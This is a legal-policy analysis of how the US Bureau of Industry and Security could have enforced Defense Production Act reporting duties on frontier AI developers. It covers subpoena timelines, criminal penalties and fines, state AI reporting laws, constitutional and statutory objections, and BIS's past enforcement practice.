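The *Bleichfeld* case suggests an optimistic timeline. Inspectors demanded the invoices and served a subpoena on May 8, 1952, and the district court heard the case on May 19 and issued its order on May 29. At that speed, a judge would have ordered the AI developer to answer by August 5. But *Bleichfeld* was about a burlap dealer's invoices, and the officials already had their forms and lawyers ready. BIS would have been asking the Justice Department to bring an unfamiliar kind of case against a company with a large legal budget.

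More realistically, BIS would have taken about a month to warn the company and clear a subpoena, the company a few weeks to refuse again, and the Justice Department another month to prepare its application, so the case would have reached court in early October. When the Securities and Exchange Commission sought to make Elon Musk testify about his purchases of Twitter stock, it applied to a federal court in October 2023, a magistrate judge ordered him to testify in February 2024, and he did so that October. On the same timetable, the AI developer would have received its order in February 2025 and answered in October 2025.

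Appeals can take longer still. In *DI Operating Company v. United States*, a tax case, the court noted that most federal appeals courts treated an order enforcing a tax summons as final, which lets the recipient appeal at once. The Seventh Circuit had held otherwise in 1951. An appeal does not automatically suspend an order, so the developer would have had to ask for a stay, a temporary hold. The table is based on the assumptions that the developer got a stay in the two appeal cases and that BIS issued its subpoena in mid-August.

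| Model for the timetable | Time taken in that case | When the AI developer would have had to answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Bleichfeld*, no appeal | 3 weeks from demand to order | August 2024 |
| Musk's testimony | 12 months from application to testimony | October 2025 |
| *Westside Ford*, with appeal | 16 months from subpoena to appeal ruling | December 2025 |
| *Wockner*, with appeal | 21 months from demand to appeal ruling | May 2026 |

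AI development moves faster than most of these cases did. A cluster at the reporting threshold would take about five weeks to perform 10^26 operations if it ran at a third of its theoretical peak. A run that started on the day of the refusal could have finished around August 19, leaving the autumn for further training, testing and release. Only a case as fast as *Bleichfeld* would have produced an order before the run ended. Leading developers were also replacing their models quickly. Anthropic, for example, released Claude 3 in March 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. By October 2025, a report on the disputed model could have described a product several generations old.

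The delay would also have carried the case past January 20, 2025, when Trump revoked the 2023 order. The government could still have sued over the earlier refusal, because section 706(b) preserves suits over liabilities that arose before a rule or order ended. Similarly, price controls expired during the dealer's case in *Wockner*, but the Ninth Circuit still enforced the inspection demand because section 705 remained in force and the dealer might still face criminal charges. By then, however, the deadline for suing over the dealer's overcharges had passed. The AI developer would have had a further reason to wait, since the new attorney general would have controlled the lawsuit and could have dropped it.

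## Fines and imprisonment

Section 705(c) of the DPA makes it a crime to willfully fail to do something that section 705, or a rule or order under it, requires, so prosecutors could have charged a company for willfully ignoring a BIS survey without first getting a subpoena or court order. The section sets a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. Another federal law raises the maximum fine for a company to at least $200,000, which is still far less than the cost of a large training run. The possible prison term and the risk to government contracts probably gave executives more reason to answer than the fine did.

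### What prosecutors would have had to prove

The 2015 rule in the Federal Register applies the criminal penalty to anyone who willfully fails to answer a survey as section 702.4 requires. If a developer had decided to ignore a survey due on July 15, 2024, prosecutors could have charged it on July 16. They would have had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the company received the survey, that it did not return an adequate answer on time, and that the failure was willful. BIS's files would normally have been enough to prove the first two.

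In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun sales, the Supreme Court explained that to prove a crime was willful, prosecutors must ordinarily show that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. They usually don't have to show that the defendant knew which law prohibited it. A company's knowledge that ignoring a BIS survey is unlawful would be easy to prove, because the survey's cover page typically explains the legal requirement to comply. A written refusal would be the best evidence against the company.

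Honest mistakes are harder to prosecute. Suppose BIS had finalized its proposed rule, and a developer had left later fine-tuning out of its count and so concluded it was under the threshold. The closest guidance is *Cheek v. United States* (1991), a criminal tax case. The Supreme Court held that an honest misunderstanding of tax law is a defense, even if it is unreasonable, but that a belief that the tax laws are unconstitutional is not. The Court justified this by the complexity of tax law, so judges might not extend it to the DPA. If they did, the developer that miscounted would have had a defense, but one that understood the survey and refused to answer because its lawyers thought BIS had exceeded its powers would not, unless a court agreed with the lawyers.

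A developer that missed the deadline while waiting for an exemption would still have broken the rule, but its request would have been good evidence that it was not defying BIS. Prosecutors would probably have brought the charge only against a company that openly refused to report or had ignored several warnings.

The one-year maximum makes the offense a misdemeanor, so prosecutors can file the charge without going to a grand jury. The usual time limit for federal crimes is five years, so they would have had until July 2029 to charge a refusal made in July 2024. Trump's revocation of the 2023 order did not change that, because section 706(b), in the U.S. Code, preserves civil suits and prosecutions for earlier offenses.

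### The company and its officers

Section 705 applies to "any person," which covers both companies and individuals. In general, a company is guilty of a federal crime if an employee commits it on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. A court cannot imprison a company, but it can impose a fine or up to five years of probation. It could require the company to file the overdue report as a condition of probation, so the government might eventually have obtained the information this way, though only after a trial or a guilty plea.

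The liability of individual executives is less clear, because BIS addresses a survey to the company, which has the duty to answer it. However, federal law treats a person who orders or willfully causes a crime as if they had committed it, so a chief executive who told staff to ignore the survey could have faced the same charge as the company. The offense requires willfulness, which rules out a director who had never heard of the survey. A policy manager who drafted the answers and then obeyed an instruction not to send them would have run some risk in theory, but prosecutors would have been more interested in whoever gave the instruction.

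### BIS could not issue fines

Neither section 705 nor the 2015 rule lets BIS impose an administrative fine. BIS can, however, fine companies for export violations without a criminal conviction. In April 2023, for example, the hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay BIS $300 million over shipments to the Chinese company Huawei.

This left BIS poorly equipped to deal with ordinary lateness. Unlike an agency that can issue fines, BIS could not charge a company a modest sum for each week a report was overdue. It could only send reminders, issue a subpoena, or ask the Justice Department to bring a criminal case over a late questionnaire. A developer that answered six weeks late, after finishing a training run, would probably have paid nothing.

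### How large the fine could have been

In 1992, Congress raised the DPA's maximum fine from $1,000 to $10,000 but did not change the prison term. Because of inflation, the fine was still worth less when BIS surveyed AI developers than when the act passed. In 1950, $1,000 had about the buying power of $13,000 in 2024.

However, section 705(c) does not set the real limit. Under 18 U.S.C. 3571, the general federal law on criminal fines, a judge may go up to the highest of these amounts:

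- the figure in the law that defines the crime, in this case $10,000;
- for a misdemeanor with a maximum sentence of more than six months, $100,000 for an individual or $200,000 for an organization;
- twice what anyone gained from the crime, or twice what it cost its victims.

Congress can exempt a particular crime from the general limits on fines by specific reference, but section 705(c) contains no exemption. Those limits date from the 1980s and were already far above $10,000 when Congress chose that figure in 1992. The BIS regulations list only the $10,000 fine, so a company that relied on them would have underestimated its maximum fine by a factor of at least 20.

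In principle, the rule on gains and losses could produce a much larger fine, but it is poorly suited to a missed report. Revenue from the unreported model would not have been a gain from failing to report, because the developer could lawfully train and sell the model whether or not it reported. Its gain was the money it saved by not answering. At an assumed $150 an hour, BIS's estimate of 333 hours a year comes to about $50,000, and twice that is still below $200,000. Prosecutors would have had a stronger case for a larger fine if, for example, someone had stolen a model's weights and used them to cause damage, but they would have had to link that loss to the missing report. They would also have had to prove the gain or loss to a jury, because the Supreme Court held in *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012) that juries must find any fact that raises a maximum fine.

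A company that ignored the January 2024 survey would have faced one charge and a maximum fine of $200,000. Under the proposed rule, a company that missed all four quarterly reports in a year could have faced a total of $800,000, but 18 U.S.C. 3572 might have limited this to $400,000. If several offenses come from a common plan and do the same kind of harm, the statute caps the total fine at one sentencing at twice the maximum for the most serious offense. A policy of not reporting seems to fit that description.

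Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* estimated that the computing used to train Gemini Ultra, a model Google announced in 2023, cost $191 million. The maximum fine of $200,000 is about 0.1 percent of that. A model large enough to require reporting would probably have cost even more to train, since the research group Epoch AI estimated that Gemini Ultra used about half the computing needed to reach the reporting threshold.

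The $10,000 fine in the regulations was about a fifth of the estimated cost of preparing a year's reports, so a company that considered only that fine would have saved money by not reporting.

### False answers

A developer also risked heavier punishment for lying to BIS about a test result or destroying the records than for simply not reporting it. Suppose a developer had found that its model could help novices grow a pathogen, but told BIS that it had run no such test. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, it is a felony to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency, even if the statement is not under oath. A false statement is material if it is capable of influencing the agency's decisions. The law also covers hiding a material fact through a trick or scheme, so a developer that reported its reassuring results and left out the alarming one might have broken it too. Destroying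 the test records to obstruct BIS could have brought a charge under 18 U.S.C. 1519, which has a much longer maximum sentence.

| What the company or executive did | Maximum prison term | Maximum fine for an individual | Maximum fine for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willfully did not answer | 1 year | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Knowingly gave a false answer | 5 years | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Destroyed records to obstruct BIS | 20 years | $250,000 | $500,000 |

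*These fines do not include the alternative of twice the gain or loss.*

It makes sense to punish false answers more heavily than missing ones, because BIS would have noticed a missing answer at once but might never have discovered a false one. A false answer also puts an individual at legal risk, because a company official normally has to certify the answers.

The easiest lie to prove would have been a company's claim that it had run no tests, since a single internal document could show otherwise. But much of what BIS wanted to know involved judgment. If novices did slightly better at a laboratory task with a model's help, a developer could have reported "no significant improvement," and many scientists might have agreed. A prosecutor would have had to show that the company knew this was untrue. A careful company could therefore have understated a worrying result without committing a crime.

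### Prison, contracts and reputation

Companies might have complied despite the small fine, because their executives could have faced prison and might have had to pay their own fines. OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, where a company can reimburse an officer's criminal fine only if the officer had no reasonable cause to believe the conduct was unlawful. An executive who had willfully ignored a survey would have trouble meeting that test.

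The maximum sentence was a year in prison, but the likely sentence was shorter. For misdemeanors of this kind without their own guideline, the federal sentencing guidelines, which judges must consider but need not follow, start at a range of zero to six months for a first offender and allow probation instead. Four convictions could add up to four years, but sentences imposed together normally run at the same time. An executive would probably have worried more about the public charge, the trial and the criminal record than about a long prison term.

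Losing government contracts could have cost a developer far more than the fine. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, a thousand times the maximum fine for one missed report. Federal purchasing rules let agencies bar a company from new contracts, generally for up to three years, after certain convictions, including for false statements. A conviction for refusing a survey would have counted only if officials decided that it showed a serious lack of business integrity or honesty. Even then, officials could have chosen not to impose a ban, and an agency that depended on a developer's models might well have preferred to keep buying them.

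A refusal could also have damaged a developer's reputation. Refusing would have been embarrassing for OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the four other companies that had promised the White House in July 2023 to share information about AI risks with governments. But few people would have noticed a missing answer unless the government had named the company or charged it.

These pressures were strongest on established companies that sold to the government and had made public promises. A well-funded newcomer with no federal contracts had much less to lose, although its executives faced the same possible prison term.

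### Larger fines under state law

California and New York have since passed reporting laws for AI developers that carry larger fines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to report a serious safety incident to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

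In both states, the attorney general can sue for the penalty in civil court without proving the case beyond a reasonable doubt. SB 53 also does not require proof that a failure to report was willful, so a developer that forgot to report could have to pay. But these civil penalties carry no prison term.

| Law | One missed report | Four missed reports | Four as a share of Gemini Ultra's computing cost |
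|---|---|---|---|
| Section 705(c), by its own figure | $10,000 | $40,000 | 0.02% |
| Section 705(c) with the general fine law, for a company | $200,000 | $400,000 to $800,000 | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | $4 million | 2.1% |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million | $10 million | 5.2% |

The table assumes that each missed report is a separate violation. Even the New York total is small compared with a training budget, but it is large enough for a company's lawyers and finance staff to take seriously. A state attorney general could recover it without proving a crime.

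The fines in both states apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, while BIS could survey a startup with no revenue. This difference matters because a new AI laboratory can raise enough money for a very large training run before it has sold anything.

### The House bill to raise the fine

H.R. 7688, the pending House bill to renew the DPA, would raise the figure in section 705(c) from $10,000 to $100,000. This would change little in practice, although the Congressional Research Service describes it as an increase in the maximum fine. The bill replaces the dollar figure without exempting the offense from the general fine law, so a judge could still choose the highest available amount, which is already $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for a company. The main effect would be to bring the figure in the statute closer to the fines already available.

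The bill would also narrow the power to demand information that the fine is meant to enforce. It would delete the words "or appropriate, in his discretion" from section 705(a), so that the government could demand only necessary information, and it would limit industry studies to information "essential" to performing them. A company on trial for ignoring questions about biological weapons tests would then have a stronger defense than it has now, because it could argue that BIS had not needed the answers.

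The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in March 2026 and reported it to the full House on April 15, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). In June its sponsor, Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio, tried to attach the text to the annual defense authorization bill. His amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026) contains the same $100,000 figure. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of August 13, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. September's stopgap extension of the DPA did not raise the fine.

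## Legal objections a refusing company could raise

Subpoenas, injunctions and prosecutions all depend on a lawful demand, so a developer that refused to report would have argued that BIS had no power to demand the information. No court ruled on this, because no company or state is known to have sued over the reporting duties. Some objections could have slowed the government or removed questions from a survey, but none was likely to defeat the whole demand.

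### Whether the DPA covers AI safety tests

Section 705(a) of the DPA covers information needed to administer the act, including for industry studies. A developer would have argued that this does not cover tests of whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen, because those tests measure the harm a product could do, while industry studies measure what companies can make, how quickly and with which suppliers.

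The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* calls the reporting duties a clear overreach and contrasts AI with missile parts and ventilators, whose link to national defense is obvious. The group also doubted that even experimental models could help with biological weapons or hacking, noting that a $5 million prize was still on offer for an AI that could match a gold medalist at the Math Olympiad. That evidence is now outdated, since systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

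Mehra (2025) makes a fuller legal case in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University. Mehra argues that presidents have used the DPA to secure tangible goods in a crisis, while AI is not in short supply, and that the reports looked more like preparation for future regulation than support for defense production. But the brief relies partly on language about ethical development, content labeling and discrimination from the order's opening policy statements. The section that invoked the DPA, 4.2(a), covered security, model weights and dangerous abilities.

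Mehra also cites *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996) for the rule that a president's order needs a clear "nexus," or connection, to the purposes of the statute behind it. In that case, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a Clinton order against federal contractors that permanently replaced striking workers. The court did so because the order conflicted with federal labor law, so the case is weaker support than it first appears. BIS could also point to a connection. Besides arguing that weapons makers would need these models, it said in the Federal Register that the reports would show whether the government had to stimulate the models' development. Title III of the DPA exists to provide that kind of support, which makes the reports easier to describe as part of administering the act.

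The best reply on safety testing comes from Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. They argue that testing for safety is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as injection molding. They also cite a 2018 BIS study of the supply chain for the C-17, an Air Force transport plane, which spent more than ten pages on suppliers' physical security and cybersecurity. The study is a good precedent for asking a developer how it protects its model weights, but a weaker one for asking whether the model could help a terrorist, because the study covered threats to the manufacturers, not threats from their product.

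A judge would have interpreted the statute without deferring to BIS, because in June 2024 the Supreme Court overturned *Chevron*, the 1984 ruling that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. An article from the National Defense University's publisher warns that this change has significant implications for mobilizing industry under the DPA (NDU Press, 2025). The change matters less for section 705, which lets the president seek what is necessary or appropriate "in his discretion," because that wording grants broad power even when a court reads it without deference.

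### What counts as national defense

The argument then turns on "national defense," which the DPA defines as programs for:

- producing or building things for the armed forces or the energy supply;
- helping other countries with their defense or their critical infrastructure;
- homeland security, stockpiling and space;
- "any directly related activity."

A second sentence adds emergency preparedness under Title VI of the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. The DPA defines critical infrastructure as physical or computer-based systems whose loss would badly damage national security, the economy or public health.

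In 1950, the Defense Production Act's definition of "national defense" covered only military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Nicastro (2024) told a House committee that each addition widened the purposes for which presidents can use the act. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper by former military appeals judge James Baker for the Georgetown University think tank CSET, concluded that the act is not limited to military equipment and could apply substantially to AI.

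Morrison Foerster set out the definition soon after Biden signed the order, but left open whether it covered the AI reports. The definition fits some kinds of information better than others.

| What the government wanted to know | Closest part of the definition | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies could build large models, and with what computing power | Military production | Strong |
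| How companies protected training and model weights | Military production | Strong |
| Whether a model could find and exploit software flaws | Critical infrastructure protection | Strong |
| Whether a model could help make biological weapons | Homeland security, emergency preparedness | Fairly strong |
| Whether a model could copy or spread itself | Military production, since a military buyer needs a model it can control | Weak |

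BIS quoted only the first sentence of this definition, leaving out critical infrastructure and emergency preparedness, and tied its questions about dangerous abilities to the needs of the defense industry. It had a more direct argument, because a pathogen released on purpose is a disaster under the Stafford Act, which covers "man-caused" events. Courts usually judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave when issuing it, so BIS would have needed to add this argument to the final version.

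A developer could still have objected that the definition covers "programs" and that BIS had not named a program that the reports would serve. It could also have argued that emergency preparedness counts only when officials carry it out under the Stafford Act, and that a BIS survey is not such an activity. These arguments are reasonable for the questions on pathogens and self-replication, but weak for those on computing power or security, which resemble what BIS has asked manufacturers for decades.

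Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota objected that "there's not a national emergency" in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024), and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, accused BIS of abusing emergency powers. This objection would have failed, because section 705 of the Defense Production Act does not require an emergency and the act's statement of policy covers peacetime.

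President George H. W. Bush raised an earlier version of this objection when he signed a renewal of the DPA in 1992. He said that using section 705 in peacetime to collect data on the industrial base would "intrude inappropriately" on people who own and work in businesses. His remark does not bind courts, and Congress added industry studies to the section in 2003.

A judge who accepted the critics' whole argument would have thrown out the entire demand. More likely, a judge would have struck the questions least connected to defense and enforced the rest. Even Mehra thinks courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries.

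### Quarterly reports without an end date

BIS surveys had traditionally covered an industry at a single point in time. The proposed rule would have required reports every quarter for as long as a company stayed above the thresholds, and would have let BIS ask about subjects the rule did not list. Bullock and colleagues, who defend the use of section 705, call the indefinite duty unusual. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation attacked it as "ongoing and indefinite."

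The statute does not limit the power to single surveys. It lets the president act "by regulation" and require "reports and the keeping of such records," and a duty to keep records normally continues. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, finds nothing in the DPA that prevents a survey from being continuous. The sentence on industry studies helps the government less, because the word "studies" suggests work that ends with findings, but it says the president's authority "includes" such studies and so does not confine the power to them.

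The Supreme Court has also allowed other agencies to require continuing reports. In *Morton Salt* (1950), which supplies the usual test for agency demands, the Court upheld a Federal Trade Commission order requiring salt producers to file detailed reports showing that they were obeying an earlier decree. Unlike AI developers, those producers had already been found to have broken the law. *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) is a closer precedent, because the Court upheld a rule requiring ordinary banks to report large cash transactions whenever they occurred.

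The open-ended questions were easier to challenge than the quarterly schedule. BIS must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it begins, and a rule that lets it ask about any risk to national security makes that step almost meaningless. OpenAI's comment on the proposal asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, which would have reduced the problem.

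This objection to the quarterly duty could not have helped a company that refused the January 2024 survey, which was a one-time request. If a court had struck down the quarterly duty, BIS could have sent a new survey every three months, each with its own defined scope. The company would have gained a narrower set of questions and some delay.

### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which concerned a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. Mehra argues that courts might treat the AI order the same way, citing the cost of compliance, possible delays to products and the 694 AI bills that state legislatures considered in 2024.

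The Supreme Court's most recent guidance is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided in February 2026. President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property during a declared emergency. The Court ruled 6 to 3 that those words did not authorize tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority, Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three relied on ordinary statutory interpretation.

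A developer could cite the opinion of those three justices, who saw no exception to the doctrine for emergency statutes and did not think the link between tariffs and foreign affairs took the case outside it. That weakens Mehra's suggestion that an AI order framed around foreign threats would be safer from this challenge. The justices also found it significant that no president had used the law to impose tariffs in its half century of existence.

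On the central issue, however, the ruling favors the government, because the emergency powers law never mentions tariffs, while section 705 explicitly mentions information, reports, records, inspections and testimony. BIS had also used section 705 for decades, including for a 1994 study of the American AI industry, so only the questions about dangerous abilities and the continuing reporting schedule were new.

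The cost of the reports was small. At $150 an hour, BIS's estimate of the yearly work comes to $750,000 across all companies. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too low, the cost would be $75 million. The student loan forgiveness program against which the Supreme Court invoked the major questions doctrine in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) would have canceled about $430 billion of debt.

The doctrine would therefore probably have failed against a duty to report. It would be a much more serious obstacle if the government claimed that section 705 let it license models or stop their release, because the section mentions neither. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, sees a similar difficulty for the most aggressive uses of Title I.

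### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, so a developer could have argued that the duty to report on its model's dangers forced it to express opinions about its own product. Two Ninth Circuit decisions about California laws would have helped this argument.

In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the court blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and give the state those assessments on request. A few weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it ruled against a law that required social media companies to tell the state how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. In both cases the court found that the state was probably compelling companies to give opinions on controversial subjects, which triggers the strictest constitutional review.

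The government would have relied on *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), in which the appeals court in Washington rejected an investment manager's compelled speech objection to filing quarterly reports of its holdings. The court noted that for this purpose the manager's only audience was the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI developers' reports would also have gone to an agency in confidence, under section 705(d). Most of the BIS questions were factual, such as how much computing a run used, where a cluster was, and how a model scored on a test.

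A few questions resembled the California laws more closely. The proposed rule covered "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security," so a developer would have had to judge for itself what counted as a concern. BIS had apparently also asked whether companies would pause development. A court in California might have struck down such questions, but it would have had little reason to excuse a developer from reporting its test scores.

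Some lawyers would argue that training a model is a form of expression. Rozenshtein calls that question unsettled when discussing a demand that a company retrain a model to remove its safety restrictions. The reporting duties did not require developers to change their models, so the argument would not have helped them much.

### Searches, burdens and trade secrets

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches gives companies little protection against a written request for business information, because the tests that courts apply to subpoenas favor the government. A company can object that a demand is too burdensome, but under *FTC v. Texaco* a burden is normally excessive only if it would seriously disrupt the company's operations. BIS estimated the burden at 333 hours per company, or about eight weeks of work for one employee. Even at ten times that figure, a firm spending hundreds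 of millions of dollars on a training run could not easily have called the work disruptive.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) offers a better argument against prosecution. Los Angeles had made it a crime for hotel owners to refuse to show their guest registers to the police on demand. The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. Part 702 has no such review either, so a developer charged with ignoring a survey could have argued that the government had to obtain a subpoena first.

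Prosecutors would have answered that a company that receives a survey has weeks to go to court, while a hotel owner has to respond to an officer at the desk. They could also have pointed out that willfully failing to file a tax return is a crime even without an earlier hearing. The government would probably have had the better argument. Even if the developer had won, BIS could have issued a subpoena and asked a judge to enforce it, so the objection would only have delayed the report.

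The Fourth Amendment would have mattered more if BIS had wanted to inspect a data center instead of asking only for written answers. Section 705 allows inspections of premises, but the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant when an owner refuses entry.

The National Taxpayers Union also says the order violated developers' property rights. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned trade secrets a pesticide maker had given to the Environmental Protection Agency, the Supreme Court held that the government could owe compensation if it disclosed or used secrets after promising to keep them confidential. That ruling would have let a developer seek money after a leak, but not withhold the report.

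### Why a company could not plead the Fifth

The Supreme Court has held since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that corporations have no Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), it added that an employee who holds a company's records must produce them even if they incriminate that employee. A chief executive could not have used this right to withhold red-team results from BIS.

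The privilege against self-incrimination does protect individuals who testify. If BIS had questioned an engineer under oath, the engineer could have refused to answer a question that might expose a crime, such as an earlier lie to a federal agency. Section 705 once gave immunity from prosecution to people who claimed the privilege and then had to testify, but Congress repealed that provision in 1970, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. Under the general law that replaced it, the government can get a court order compelling a witness to testify if it agrees not to use the testimony against them. The privilege could therefore have delayed one person's answers, but the company would still have owed its report.

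### How a company could have raised its objections

A company's simplest course was to refuse to comply and wait. If the Justice Department applied to enforce a subpoena, the company could have raised its legal objections in response. In the meantime it would have risked prosecution, even if its objections were sincere.

Suing first would have reduced that risk. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Supreme Court let drug companies challenge a labeling rule before the government enforced it, because they otherwise had to choose between costly compliance and possible penalties. A developer that received the January 2024 survey faced a similar choice. It could have sued in California, where the compelled speech rulings were most favorable, and asked for a temporary order suspending the deadline. Suing would have been harder after BIS issued a subpoena, because courts usually tell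 recipients to save their objections for the enforcement hearing. Companies could not challenge the September 2024 proposal in court, because a company generally cannot sue over a rule until it is final.

A cautious company would probably have answered under protest and then sued. Rozenshtein, drawing on Bullock's analysis, expects a company facing a Title I order to comply under protest and immediately seek a restraining order, given the criminal penalties. This strategy works less well against a reporting duty, because officials can read the answers before a judge rules. The company could still have asked a court to order the government to return or destroy the answers. In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court held that an appeal could continue after the tax authorities had received the disputed tapes, because a court could still order that remedy for the copies.

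Section 707 of the DPA makes this course safer by protecting a company from liability for acts that result from complying with a rule or order under the act, even if a court later finds the rule or order invalid. A developer that broke a confidentiality agreement with its cloud provider to answer BIS could have invoked that protection.

The company could also have reported its computing power and security measures while objecting to questions that asked for opinions. For a developer that objected to only part of the survey, this was a better plan than refusing everything, because it would have shown good faith and left a judge with only a few disputed questions.

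### The lawsuits that did not come

The only known lawsuit to arise from the reporting duties sought government records and did not challenge the duties. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation filed it under the Freedom of Information Act on January 26, 2024, the day BIS sent its survey. According to Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024), the foundation wanted to know why the administration had invoked the DPA, and its November requests had gone unanswered.

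The order drew more political opposition than litigation. Twenty states, led by Utah, filed a comment criticizing it in February 2024. The Washington Times (2024) reported in March that the House Oversight Committee was divided over whether the order was an illegal abuse of power. But a state would have had trouble showing that the reporting duties harmed it, since those duties fell on companies. The 12 states that joined five small businesses in one of the tariff cases could claim a more direct injury because they were challenging a tax on imports.

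Bullock concluded in October 2024 that any challenge would probably have to come from one of the AI companies that owed reports. A trade association could also have sued on behalf of a member that had received the survey. No company or association sued, and the leading developers' comments on the proposed rule gave little sign that they wanted to. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of quarterly, and requested more time to answer, clearer definitions and secure handling of its information. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI objected to mandatory reporting itself.

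## What was enforced in practice, and how the duties ended

When BIS surveyed AI developers in January 2024, it had been sending companies mandatory questionnaires for almost four decades. No public evidence shows that it ever took a company to court for refusing to answer one. Web searches for subpoenas, prosecutions, non-response and response rates in BIS surveys found no enforcement case, but they would miss a dispute recorded only in court files. The AI survey led to no known enforcement either, and Trump revoked the 2023 order less than a year after BIS sent the survey.

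### How BIS handled missing answers

BIS could have cited a past case when it explained its penalties in the Federal Register in 2015, but it described the subpoena, the court order, contempt and the criminal charge without giving an example of using any of them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually relies on persuasion. Its *Generic Clearance for National Security and Critical Technology Assessments*, a filing with the White House budget office (OMB), describes compliance staff who check every submission and usually e-mail the company if questions remain. On its web page for survey recipients, *Industrial Base Surveys*, BIS also promises that a company's answers will not affect its eligibility for government funding.

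It is hard to tell how many companies ignore these surveys. OMB's form is where agencies that have run a survey before are asked to report its response rate, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave no rate and said it would describe its sampling plans survey by survey. In one of those later filings, *Defense Industrial Base Assessment*, BIS marked the whole section on statistical methods "Not applicable."

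That filing covered a 2015 survey of about 10,400 organizations in the defense supply chain, for which BIS budgeted the pay of two employees over three years. If 5 percent of the recipients had ignored the survey, the two employees would have had 520 organizations to pursue. They could hardly have prepared that many subpoenas, and they had little need to, because the survey would still have been useful with a few hundred responses missing.

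BIS could not have been as relaxed with AI developers as it was with the companies in its large surveys. It thought at most 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, so one refusal could have hidden the most capable model in the country.

Smaller surveys do not settle the question either. In January 2024, BIS also surveyed a sample of US industry about its use of older types of chips made in China. The *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, published by BIS, calls the sample representative. Kharon, a company that analyzes security risks in trade, reported that 97 end users responded, but the response rate can't be calculated without the number BIS asked.

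### Threats in 2011 and 2021

In 2011 BIS sent a mandatory survey to telecommunications companies, including AT&T and Verizon. According to a Bloomberg News report that November, BIS asked for a detailed account of the foreign-made hardware and software in their networks and any suspicious equipment they had found. Officials were worried about Chinese spying. The companies faced the same criminal penalties as AI developers did in 2024, and the questions were just as sensitive, since the answers could have shown an attacker the weak points in a network.

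No known subpoena or prosecution followed the survey. When BIS asked for comments on its 2015 rule, a member of the public wrote that in 2011 the government had "seized equipment from telecommunications companies for criminal charges," apparently a garbled memory of the survey. BIS replied that it does not seize property under the DPA in connection with criminal charges, and it did not mention the survey.

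The 2021 case is more informative because the threat and much of the response were public. In September 2021, during a global chip shortage, Commerce asked chip makers and their customers for information on inventories, orders and bottlenecks. Its questions to chip makers included the names of the three largest customers for each product. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters that if companies did not cooperate, she would have no choice but to compel them.

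The threat was credible because Congress had already required Commerce to conduct a mandatory survey of the same industry, microelectronics. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this requirement came from the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, which called for using section 705 of the DPA.

Commerce received more than 150 responses to its voluntary request and said in January 2022 that nearly every major chip producer had answered. But TSMC of Taiwan, the largest contract chip maker, said it had disclosed no customer-specific information, and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix also held back sensitive details. Commerce had asked for customers' names and largely did not get them. It is not known to have compelled any of the three companies to supply the missing information.

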